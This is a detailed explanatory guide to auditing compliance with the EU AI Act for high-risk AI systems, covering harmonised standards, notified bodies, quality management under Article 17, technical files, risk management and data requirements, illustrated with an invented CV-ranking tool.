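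EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete the process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. A company that followed it that summer may have built a sound quality management system, but had no presumption of conformity until October.

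There is also some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity for EN 18286 covers Article 17, which the standard supports. The Commission's request describes the presumption for Articles 9 to 15, but the amended Article 40(2) also refers to a presumption for the provider obligations, which include Article 17. Relying on the standard is therefore reasonable, but a careful company also keeps a table showing how its procedures directly meet each point of Article 17.

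When a company claims to follow a standard, an auditor should check that the Commission has cited that edition and that the company has applied the relevant clauses. Annex ZA of the draft standard on logging links the standard's contents to the Act's requirements, so an auditor can check there what a presumption would cover. Some related documents create no presumption, including CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a draft guide to how the standards fit together. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, is not a substitute for following EN 18286.

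The Omnibus refers to another way to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. A high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as compliant if it meets that law's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity covers them. The company must still show that the system is accurate and robust.

Following a standard is voluntary, but the legal advantage of doing so gives the standard's drafters considerable influence over what compliance means in practice. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

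### Which standards exist

The titles below come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's government published in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. "In development" means the standard was on the July list of unfinished work, so it may have advanced since.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
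| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent for consultation on 28 May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development |
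| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy of language processing | 15 | In development as an international standard |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Sent for consultation on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 | In development |

In the consultation stage, called the enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on a draft. The closing date for risk management comes from *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry by DIN, the German standards body. The logging draft reached the enquiry 15 months after its due date of February 2025, according to CEN's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN's entry for the cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, shows a delay of more than eight months.

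In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the delayed standards, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and agreed to skip the final formal vote on any standard that received a positive result at the enquiry stage. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the planned publication date for the logging standard is already five months after that.

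The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on schedule and its citation takes as long, the presumption of conformity for logging would begin around the end of August 2027, leaving companies three months before the Annex III rules apply. The logging draft also refers to the risk management draft for some of its requirements, so a company cannot fully apply the logging draft until the risk management draft is settled.

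The ranking tool can go through internal control whether or not the standards are ready. Until they are, the company can use the drafts to help choose its methods, but the drafts may change, and following them gives no presumption of conformity.

### What missing standards mean for biometric systems

Under Article 43(1), biometric providers must use a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available, or if standards exist but the providers have applied them only in part. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

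The citation of EN 18286 does not let them use internal control, because the choice of route depends on standards for the system's own requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation. The draft standard on logging may matter most here, because it has a separate clause on remote biometric identification that covers the periods of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review matches.

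Standards will probably be published one at a time, and Article 43(1), the rule for biometric systems, does not make clear what happens when they cover only some of the requirements. The rule for products expressly requires the standards to cover every requirement, but Article 43(1) has no such wording. A provider could argue that it may use internal control once it has applied every standard that exists. But if an authority disagreed, the provider would have sold its system without a valid conformity assessment. Using a notified body is safer until the Commission or a court settles the point.

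Common specifications could fill the gap, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted any for high-risk AI. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the general rules on standards. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the changes would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Because they are still only proposed, a company planning a December 2027 launch cannot count on them.

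### Who may act as a notified body

A company that needs a notified body has to find one with the right designation. According to *Notification*, a page by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), a national authority verifies that an organisation is competent, designates it, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

A notified body is designated only for certain types of system. The Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that describe this scope by product or biometric use and by technology. For the shop system, the company would look for a body with code AIB 0203 (emotion recognition) and probably AIH 0204 (machine learning on images and video). If it built the system on a general-purpose model, the technology code would be AIH 0301 instead. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure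 for a type of system affects the requirements that assessment bodies must meet.

It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, an undated trade press article, reports that some states were late even in appointing the authorities that designate them. A biometric provider should check the Commission's public list of notified bodies and ask any body with the right codes when it could start. A shortage of notified bodies could delay a launch even if the provider's evidence is complete.

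The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under product laws assess AI in products before they are designated under the AI Act. For example, a body that certifies medical devices may assess the AI in them if its national authority has checked it against the Act's main rules on independence and competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It can submit a single application under both laws where the product law provides for one, and reuse documents from its earlier designation.

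The text leaves some doubt about what happens after that date. Recital 18 describes the power to assess AI as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. A notified body that applies on time could therefore argue that it may continue assessing AI while its application is pending. A device manufacturer should ask its notified body whether it has applied and whether it expects a decision before August 2028.

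The AI Office supervises many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission instead of directly to a notified body, and the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. This arrangement will mainly affect biometric systems, because it excludes most AI in regulated products. If the shop system's developer had also built the underlying general-purpose model, the developer would have to apply to the Commission but would still pay the notified body directly.

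## What do auditors check in the quality management system?

Before testing the ranking tool, an auditor looks at how the company builds it, because a test result applies to only one version. Suppose version 2.1 passes a test for name effects, and the company then retrains the scoring component and releases version 2.2 without repeating the test. The passing result now applies to a version that is no longer in use. A working quality management system gives the auditor some reason to expect that engineers will repeat the test, and its records show which version each result belongs to.

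The quality management system is also the first thing the company must verify under internal control. The law firm CMS's commentary, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, predicts that authorities will check the system's records first when questions arise. However, a sound system proves little about the product. A company can follow its system consistently and still build a biased tool, and only tests of the tool will expose the bias.

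### The thirteen elements of Article 17

The European Union's *Article 17* requires written policies, procedures and instructions that cover at least thirteen elements, lettered (a) to (m).

| What the elements govern | Elements | A question about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Building and changing the system | (a) compliance strategy, including how the company manages modifications; (b) design; (c) development and quality control; (d) testing; (e) technical specifications | Who decides whether a change needs new tests? |
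| Data and risk | (f) data management; (g) risk management | Who may add CVs to the training data? |
| Contact with the outside world after release | (h) monitoring; (i) reporting serious incidents; (j) communication with authorities, customers and others | Who reads a complaint from a rejected applicant? |
| Running the organisation | (k) record-keeping; (l) resources, including security of supply; (m) responsibilities of management and staff | Who can stop a release? |

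Some elements take more work than their wording suggests. Under point (d), the company must state which tests it will run and how often. Under point (e), it must write down how it will meet each requirement that no harmonised standard fully covers. Most of the standards are unfinished, so this document will be long. The entry for human oversight, for example, might describe a test in which recruiters try to override wrong rankings, and set a pass mark for it.

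Point (l) includes security of supply, which matters to a company that licenses its model from a supplier. If the supplier can withdraw the model with 90 days' notice but the company needs four months to test a replacement, the company could be left with a product it can't run or lawfully replace.

An auditor can check point (i) with a drill agreed with management beforehand. According to CMS, a serious incident must be reported within 15 days at most, or within ten days after a death and two days for critical infrastructure. On a Friday afternoon, the auditor sends the support desk an invented complaint that the tool rejects every applicant over 55. If the complaint is still in the support queue ten days later, the company would probably miss a real deadline.

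Banks, like makers of medical devices, can build on their existing procedures. A bank that complies with the EU's internal governance rules for financial institutions is treated as meeting Article 17, except for its requirements on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286:2026 turns the thirteen elements into more detailed requirements. The European Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN describes it as a standard for any sector, aimed mainly at organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

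In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN defines quality as compliance with all the requirements that the AI Act places on providers. CMS contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which focuses on customer satisfaction. Under EN 18286, a tool that ranks job applications would be of poor quality if recruiters could not override it, even if employers loved that it reduced 3,000 applications to 20 in a minute.

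Clauses 4 to 6 of the draft cover the compliance strategy, documents, management responsibility and planning. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and communication. Clause 8 covers the product's initial design, verification, validation, data management and documentation. Clause 9 covers deployment, suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents, and clause 10 covers reviews of how well the quality management system works. The numbering may differ in the final edition, so an audit report should cite that edition.

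The draft is more specific than the Act in several places. By CMS's reading, a company must set acceptance criteria for its tests, run them under reproducible conditions, and keep written evidence. It must also control unintended changes, such as a drop in accuracy. If a system continues to learn after release, the company can plan the permitted changes in advance, but it must document how it will validate them and their cumulative effect.

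Following the standard appears to give a presumption of conformity only with Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which covers drawing up and updating the technical file. An auditor should confirm this in the Commission's decision and in Annex ZA of the final edition. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, describes the standard as complementing others on subjects such as risk management, data governance and accuracy. A company could therefore follow every clause of the standard and still have no presumption that its training data are representative or its rankings accurate.

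The presumption of conformity also depends on whether staff follow the procedures. If an authority finds that engineers ignore them, the company is not following the standard, even if its handbook closely matches the text.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The company may already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate means a certification body has checked how the organisation governs its AI. EN 18286 instead focuses on the conformity of each AI system, so CMS calls its approach "product centric".

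A company can meet the ISO standard and still not comply with Article 17. CMS lists serious incident reporting, post-market monitoring and technical documentation among the subjects on which EN 18286 goes further than the ISO standard. For example, a certified company might have a good general procedure for AI incidents that omits the EU's deadlines and the authority that must receive the report.

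An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also has no legal role in the conformity assessment, because the Commission has not cited that standard for the Act. The company does not need a certificate for EN 18286 either, since it may check its own compliance with the standard.

The company can still reuse the procedures behind its ISO certificate. Annex D of the draft EN 18286 shows which of the draft's clauses correspond to parts of ISO/IEC 42001, so the company can concentrate on the gaps. An auditor should first read the scope printed on the certificate. If the scope covers only the company's customer service chatbot, the certificate is not evidence of how the company builds the ranking tool.

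### Tracing one release

To find out whether staff follow the procedures, an auditor picks one release and reconstructs its history. The auditor should make the choice, because the company is likely to offer its best-documented release. An urgent fix is a good candidate, since people in a hurry tend to skip steps. In this invented example, the auditor traces version 2.2 of the ranking tool:

1. **Product.** The auditor takes a copy of the version that the company intends to sell and records its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
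2. **Request.** A ticket of 6 September 2027 asks for better recognition of vocational qualifications. A colleague assessed the effect on risks and on the intended purpose before the work began.
3. **Work.** The code repository shows that engineers added 4,000 CVs and retrained the scoring component. The data manager had approved the new CVs.
4. **Tests.** The team set the pass marks on 20 September. The test report of 14 October shows that the new version met them all.
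5. **Approval.** The product manager approved the release on 15 October, and the company's list of responsibilities gives her that power.
6. **Documents.** The technical file and the instructions both describe version 2.2.

The fingerprint in the test report does not match the one the auditor recorded, although the paperwork looks complete. On 16 October, an engineer corrected an error in how the tool reads dates. The correction is two lines long and may be harmless, but a misread date can change an applicant's calculated years of experience and therefore the ranking. Nobody tested or approved the version the company intends to sell. CMS reads the draft standard as requiring validation before release even for changes that are not substantial.

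An auditor who records a finding needs to know how common the problem is. Suppose the company has made 40 internal releases and changed four of them after approval. A random sample of ten would miss all four about 30% of the time, and a sample of 20 would miss them about 5% of the time. If the fingerprints are in a database, the auditor can compare all 40 with a short script, then trace only a few by hand.

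### Interviews, training records and supplier records

The auditor then interviews the people named in the trail, one at a time and without their managers. "Tell me about the last release you stopped" is a better question than "Do you follow the procedure?", because anyone can answer yes to the second. If the product manager has approved all 40 releases, the engineers may be very good, or her approval may be a formality. Timestamps can help the auditor tell which. If she approved most releases within two minutes of receiving a 40-page test report, she probably did not read the reports.

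Auditors also need to check what people say in interviews. If an engineer says that the head of sales decides when to release and the product manager signs afterwards, the auditor can compare the approval date with the date sales staff announced the release to customers.

An auditor checking staff training records would do best to start with the people who did the work, because a list from the HR department may omit a contractor who labelled a third of the CVs used to train the AI system. An attendance certificate shows only that someone attended the training, so the auditor could ask two labellers to apply the company's labelling guide separately to the same 50 CVs and compare their answers.

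The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Article 4 so that a provider must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The draft standard EN 18286 goes further, according to CMS, and calls for competence that fits the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, technology and data. A one-hour introduction to AI for all staff may therefore satisfy Article 4 but leave the labellers unprepared for their task.

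The draft requires the company to evaluate suppliers before choosing them, monitor them and evaluate them again later. The auditor can ask the model's supplier for all the change notices it sent in the past year and compare them with the company's records. If the supplier sent five notices and the company logged three, the auditor checks what changed in the other two and whether anyone repeated the tests.

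Free and open-source components need a different check. Their makers do not have to sign a written agreement with the provider, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the ranking tool uses an open-source library to read PDF files, the company may have no one to ask for information, so it has to test each new version of the library itself.

The examples below are invented.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
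|---|---|---|
| Staff follow the change procedure | A procedure that the director signed last month | Twenty randomly chosen releases whose fingerprints match the tested and approved files |
| The product manager can stop a release | An organisation chart | A release she stopped in August, with her reasons and the corrected version |
| Labellers know their task | A list of people who attended a course | Two labellers who worked separately and agreed on 47 of 50 CVs |
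| The company keeps track of its model supplier | The supplier's own security certificate | A log of all five change notices, with the tests that followed each one |

A new quality management system produces little evidence of this kind. If a company adopts its procedures in November 2027 and is audited in December, the auditor can check whether the procedures are complete, but not whether staff still follow them when a deadline is close. A company that plans to launch in early 2028 should therefore use its procedures for several releases before the audit.

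### Which reliefs apply to smaller companies

In Recital 146 of the original Act, the European Union (2024) described the quality management system as "one of the most costly obligations". The Act reduces this burden for smaller companies in several ways, with different size limits.

| Relief | Small or medium-sized enterprise | Small mid-cap, such as the example company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
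| Quality management system in proportion to the provider's size, Article 17(2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified compliance with certain elements of the quality management system, Article 63(1) | Yes, if it has no partner or linked enterprises | No | No |
| Simplified form for the technical file, Article 11(1) | Yes | Yes | No |

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, opened the simplified quality management system to all small and medium-sized enterprises. Previously, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use it. The European Commission had planned guidelines on the simplified elements that also included small mid-caps, but the final law does not include them. The example company, which has 400 employees, could wrongly expect to qualify if it relies on a guide based on that plan.

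The company can still scale its procedures to its size under Article 17(2). It could appoint one quality manager instead of setting up a department, and keep change requests, reviews and approvals in the ticket system its engineers already use. Its procedure for contacting authorities might fit on two pages. But the same paragraph requires every provider to maintain the degree of rigour and the level of protection needed for compliance. The company could not use its small team as a reason to let engineers approve their own changes to the scoring component, because an unfair ranking harms an applicant equally whatever the company's size.

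A competitor with 40 employees and no partner or linked enterprises could use the simplified version for the elements that the Commission's guidelines specify. It would lose that option if a large software group bought it. Even with the simplified version, it would have to meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, monitor its system after release and report serious incidents, because Article 63(2) allows no exemption from those duties.

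## What must the technical file and risk file prove?

The technical file must show that one version of the ranking tool meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for an authority to check, whereas the quality management system covers how the company works. The risk file holds the records the company produces while managing the tool's risks under Article 9. The Act has no separate rule on a "risk file", but the technical file must describe the risk management system in detail, so the company can keep both files together.

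### Annex IV, point by point

Annex IV sets out the minimum contents of the technical file in nine points, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* reproduces.

| Point | What the file must contain | What an assessor can check for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description: intended purpose, version, links to other systems, hardware, user interface, instructions | Whether the file describes the version and the use that the company is selling |
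| 2(a) | Development methods, including any pre-trained models | Which parts the company built and which it licensed |
| 2(b) | Design logic, assumptions, what the system optimises for, trade-offs | What a high score means |
| 2(c) | Architecture and computing resources | Which component feeds which |
| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data | Whether the CVs come from the countries and sectors where the company plans to sell |
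| 2(e) | Assessment of the human oversight measures needed | Why the company believes a recruiter can interpret a score |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Whether a later update stays within the plan |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data, metrics, logs and signed reports | Who tested which version, and when |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Whether the product contains them |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Whether the instructions disclose the weaknesses that the tests found |
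| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Whether a good result on the metric means a fair and useful ranking |
| 5 | The risk management system | Whether each risk leads to a measure and a test |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Whether the list matches the code repository |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Whether the Commission has cited the standards the company relies on |
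| 8 | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Whether it covers the same system |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring after release | Whether the plan would detect the weaknesses listed under point 3 |

An auditor can use point 2(b) to find a problem before anyone runs a test. Suppose the file describes the score as a measure of "suitability", but the engineers trained the scoring component to predict which applicants past recruiters had invited. A tool that copies past invitations may also copy the prejudices behind them. The file misdescribes what the tool does, so the auditor can record a finding straight away.

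Point 4 requires the company to justify its choice of metric. If the company measures how often the tool's top 20 includes the person the employer eventually hired, the tool could score well and still leave out good applicants whom nobody interviewed. The company should acknowledge this weakness in the file and add a metric that covers it.

Some gaps in the technical file are normal. The company signs the declaration only after the conformity assessment, so an auditor who arrives earlier will find a draft under point 8 of Annex IV. The annex also requires information only "as applicable", so a software company can leave out photographs of a physical product. A one-line reason beside each omission shows that the company considered the point.

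An auditor can test the whole file by picking ten factual statements from it at random and asking the company to produce the evidence for each within an hour. Suppose the company produces evidence for seven. The other three statements may be true, but each is a finding until the company can support it.

### The simplified form for smaller companies

The example company is a small mid-cap, so it may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, according to the European Commission's online summary, *Article 11*. If it does so, it must use a form drawn up by the Commission rather than write its own shorter file.

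It is unclear whether the Commission had published the form by early December 2026, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. The example company should therefore plan for the full Annex IV file and switch to the form only if it is available in time.

The form would simplify only how the company presents the information. The company must still run the tests and manage the risks. Notified bodies must accept the form, but none will review the ranking tool, because it goes through internal control. A market surveillance authority can still request all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity, so the company needs to keep the full test reports that support any short answers on the form.

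### Risk management under Article 9

The company first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks the tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use it as intended. One risk is that the tool misreads a foreign diploma and ranks a qualified nurse below applicants without a diploma. The company must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If employers use it to fill apprenticeships, some applicants will be 16 and have almost no work experience to score.

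Next, the company estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The tool is meant to help recruiters decide which CVs to read first. A recruiter with 3,000 applications may instead reject everyone with a score below 60 without opening their CVs. The company can foresee this by watching a few recruiters at work. After release, it must also evaluate any risks it finds in monitoring data.

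Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the company can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. This excludes a recruiter's prejudice during an interview but includes a recruiter's blind trust in the score, because the company decides how the screen presents the score. An auditor should ask to see the risks the company excluded, since this limit is a convenient excuse for dropping awkward ones.

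The company then chooses measures in a set order of preference, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in Article 9(5):

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add controls for risks that the company cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

If a recruiter might reject everyone who scores below 60, the company could replace the score with a short explanation of each match. If that is not feasible, the tool could require the recruiter to open a CV before rejecting the applicant. A warning in the manual is the last resort. If most measures in a risk file are warnings, the auditor should ask why the engineers could not change the design.

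Article 9(2)(d) requires measures for the risks of intended use and does not mention misuse. However, Article 9(5) covers the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2, including those from misuse. A company that lists foreseeable misuse but does nothing about it would have to defend a very narrow reading of the law.

Measures can also interfere with each other. If the company hides employment dates from the scoring component, the tool may treat applicants with career breaks more fairly but become worse at filling jobs that require recent experience. Article 9(4) requires the company to consider such interactions, and point 2(b) of Annex IV requires it to document the trade-off.

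The company must test the tool before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the tool overall. The overall judgement matters because several small risks can fall on the same person. For example, an applicant with a foreign diploma, a career break and a translated CV faces three risks at once, even if each looks minor on its own.

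### What the draft standard on risk management adds

The draft standard prEN 18228, on which DIN consulted in Germany, expands Article 9 into a more detailed procedure. It treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and accept different levels of the same risk.

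The May 2026 draft, which the Slovenian standards institute also circulated, has separate clauses on the risk management plan, staff competence, the test plan and the evaluation of overall remaining risk. The test plan must be a written document in the risk file. Under the draft, foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so a company must also account for recruiters who misuse the system through carelessness.

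The draft is not intended for managing risks to the organisation itself, such as bad press or the loss of a large customer. Many companies already keep a register of such risks. An auditor who receives that register instead of a risk file should check whether it covers harm to the applicants. If every entry describes harm to the company, the company has not begun the work that Article 9 requires.

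The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. Probability and severity are easier to apply to a burn from a faulty device than to discrimination, because people may disagree about how severe discrimination is. The draft therefore includes an annex on setting criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) adds that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

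### Tracing one risk from start to finish

An auditor checks whether the process works by picking a risk and following it through the files to a test result. The table shows a complete row from the ranking tool's risk file, displayed vertically to make it easier to read. All entries are invented.

| Link | Entry in the risk file | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The tool ranks an applicant lower because of a 12-month parental leave, and she misses the top 20 that recruiters usually read | Compares the entry with complaints and with the data the tool uses |
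| Estimate | In August 2027, version 2.1 dropped the CV with the leave from the top 20 in 60 of 500 pairs. Severity is high, because applicants lose the chance of a job and most of those affected are women | Recounts the 60 from the raw results |
| Requirement | Article 9(5), reduce the risk by design; Article 10(2)(g), prevent and mitigate bias | Checks that the list is complete |
| Measure | Engineers removed gaps between jobs from the scoring data. The instructions describe the remaining effect | Inspects the code and reads the instructions |
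| Pass mark | Set on 20 September 2027: no more than 8 of 500 new pairs | Compares the date with that of the first test on the new pairs |
| Test | Report 31 of 22 November 2027, on version 2.3 | Compares the version's digital fingerprint with the one intended for sale |
| Result | 6 of 500 pairs | Repeats the test |
| Remaining risk | The product manager accepted it on 25 November and gave her reasons | Checks her authority, and her reasons against the company's criteria |

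The two CVs in each pair have the same qualifications and total experience, but only one includes the leave. The tool ranks each CV against the same group of other applicants. The testers count the pairs in which only the CV without the leave reaches the top 20.

The pass mark allows for chance. If the tool dropped the CV with the leave in 3% of such pairs, a random sample of 500 pairs would contain eight or fewer failures less than 4% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 3%, provided the pairs resemble the CVs employers will upload.

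A row can look complete and still have a missing link. An earlier edition of this row cited the 14 October test report on version 2.2. The correction to how the tool reads dates came later and was untested, so the auditor recorded a finding. The auditor would also record a finding if a measure had no test or if a pass mark was dated after the result.

Someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as well as measure it. Six failures in 500 is 1.2%. At that rate, if 10,000 applicants with such a leave would otherwise reach a top 20 each year, about 120 of them would miss it. The company chose the pass mark, so an authority may disagree with it. Even if the system passes, the effect may still be unlawful under anti-discrimination law.

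An auditor who only follows the file's existing rows will miss any risk that nobody wrote down. The auditor also needs to look for risks outside the file, for example by asking recruiters and rejected applicants what goes wrong with such tools, and then check whether the file covers them.

### Checklists that an auditor can borrow

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) links the Act's requirements to methods for checking them. It groups the legal duties under 11 headings: seven principles from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It then divides these into 48 smaller requirements and assigns 66 verification activities to them, drawing on international standards, an audit manual, data protection law and research papers.

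Each activity has two labels. The first shows whether it is a control, such as checking a procedure, or a test of how the system behaves. The second shows whether it concerns data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. An auditor can use the labels to spot a file with many procedures but few tests.

The mapping consists mostly of procedures, with 53 controls and 13 tests. For example, it classes manual override as a control, but an auditor of the ranking tool should have a recruiter try the override. The mapping also needs some legal corrections. The activity it lists under risk analysis is deciding whether the system is high-risk under Article 6, which is a different task from analysing risks under Article 9. It also attributes the duty to keep automatic logs to Article 18, but that duty is in Article 19.

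Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to one AI tool, which detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Some entries record completed work, such as tests with simulated attacks, while others are recommendations. The case shows that the mapping can organise evidence for a real product, but not that two auditors using it would reach the same conclusions.

A second toolkit, specific to recruitment, comes from *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). It breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, which the researchers developed with the compliance and software teams of a partner bank. One question is which languages the tool supports for CVs and how the company verified the quality of any translation.

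The researchers illustrated the toolkit with a simplified example, calculating matching scores, using one question for each article. They have not yet studied how well it works for companies, and job applicants took no part in its design. It may help an auditor avoid overlooking a topic, but there is no evidence yet that companies using it produce better files.

The example company would need to adapt the questions in three places:

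- **Training data.** The toolkit assumes that the company uses a licensed model without further training, so its data questions cover only test data. The example company trains its own scoring component and must add questions about training data.
- **Sensitive data.** The toolkit refers to Article 10(5) for the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias. The Digital Omnibus moved those rules to Article 4a.
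- **Impact assessment.** One question asks for the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. That duty falls on certain deployers, such as public bodies, and not on the provider.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has also produced guides and checklists from its regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. Following them gives no presumption of conformity. A company should check any edition against the amended Act before using it.

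### What evidence can a company get about a model it licensed?

The Act gives the company two main ways to get information from the supplier of its licensed model.

The first is the documentation that Article 53 requires from model suppliers. According to Punzi and colleagues, companies building on the model receive the part listed in Annex XII, which gives only high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Only the AI Office and national authorities can get the fuller documentation in Annex XI, which includes the reasons for key design choices. An inspector may therefore be able to learn more about the model than the company that must sign the declaration.

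A voluntary code of practice for model suppliers largely keeps this division, though it includes a standard documentation form. The form is worth requesting because it covers the model's known limitations and how to integrate it. However, it is weak evidence that the ranking tool works, because the supplier did not write it about ranking job applicants.

The second is the written agreement under Article 25(4), which must cover what the company needs to comply fully with the Act. For the ranking tool, useful terms would include:

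- notice of every change to the model, and access to the old version while the company tests the new one;
- permission to run tests for bias and security;
- the supplier's own test results for each language in which the company sells the tool;
- a deadline for answering questions from an authority.

Standard terms that the company accepted online may contain none of these. Both parties must make the agreement, so the company cannot blame only the supplier if it is missing. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet done so. In the meantime, they point to model clauses for public purchasers of AI and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law.

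If an employer becomes the new provider of the ranking tool by retraining it, the example company may also have to supply evidence under Article 25(2). Under the amended text, the company must give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. Because Article 25(5) preserves trade secret protection, the company should prepare a version of its file that it can share.

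### What to do when a supplier refuses

The company should first send a specific written request, which is harder to refuse than a request for all documentation. For example, it could ask for the model's error rate on Polish text and explain why it needs the figure for its accuracy tests. If the supplier objects on grounds of confidentiality, it could show the documents to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or run the company's test itself and return the results.

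If the supplier still refuses, the company can test the model by running its own CVs through the finished tool. This is often better evidence than the supplier's brochure because it measures how the tool performs in the company's own use. But if the supplier trained the model on the same public CVs that the company uses for testing, the results may look better than they should. The company can reduce that risk by testing with CVs that have never been public.

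The next option is to depend less on the model. The company could use the model only to extract text from CVs and do the scoring with its own component, or it could stop supporting a language for which it has no evidence. The company would then have to change the intended purpose, the instructions and the sales material to match.

The last option is to replace the model. Punzi and colleagues note that open models allow additional evidence, such as an analysis of which CV features affect the score, although their inner workings can remain hard to understand. Changing models would mean repeating the affected tests, which could delay the launch by months.

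The auditor should keep the supplier's refusal in the file as proof that the company asked. The company still needs evidence that the tool meets the requirement. Without it, the finding stays open and the company should not sign the declaration.

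## How do auditors judge the training and test data?

An accurate description of 40,000 CVs in a technical file doesn't show that they were the right CVs to train on. Article 10 of the AI Act sets the requirements for the data themselves. It covers training data, which a model learns from; validation data, which engineers use to adjust the model; and test data, which they hold back to measure the adjusted model's performance.

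### The requirements, with a record and a test for each

The requirements below follow Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), slides by the head of the working group drafting the European standards on data and bias. The Digital Omnibus left paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 10 unchanged. The records and tests are suggestions for the ranking tool.

| Requirement in Article 10 | Record | Test |
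|---|---|---|
| (2)(a) Design choices | A note on why the company chose these CVs, languages and labels | Compare the note with the files the engineers used |
| (2)(b) Origin, and the original purpose of personal data | A source list, with a contract or privacy notice for each batch | Trace 20 random CVs to their source |
| (2)(c) Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | The labelling guide, cleaning scripts and version history | Rerun the cleaning on the raw files |
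| (2)(d) Assumptions about what the data measure | A statement of what each label stands for | Ask recruiters to judge a sample without seeing the labels |
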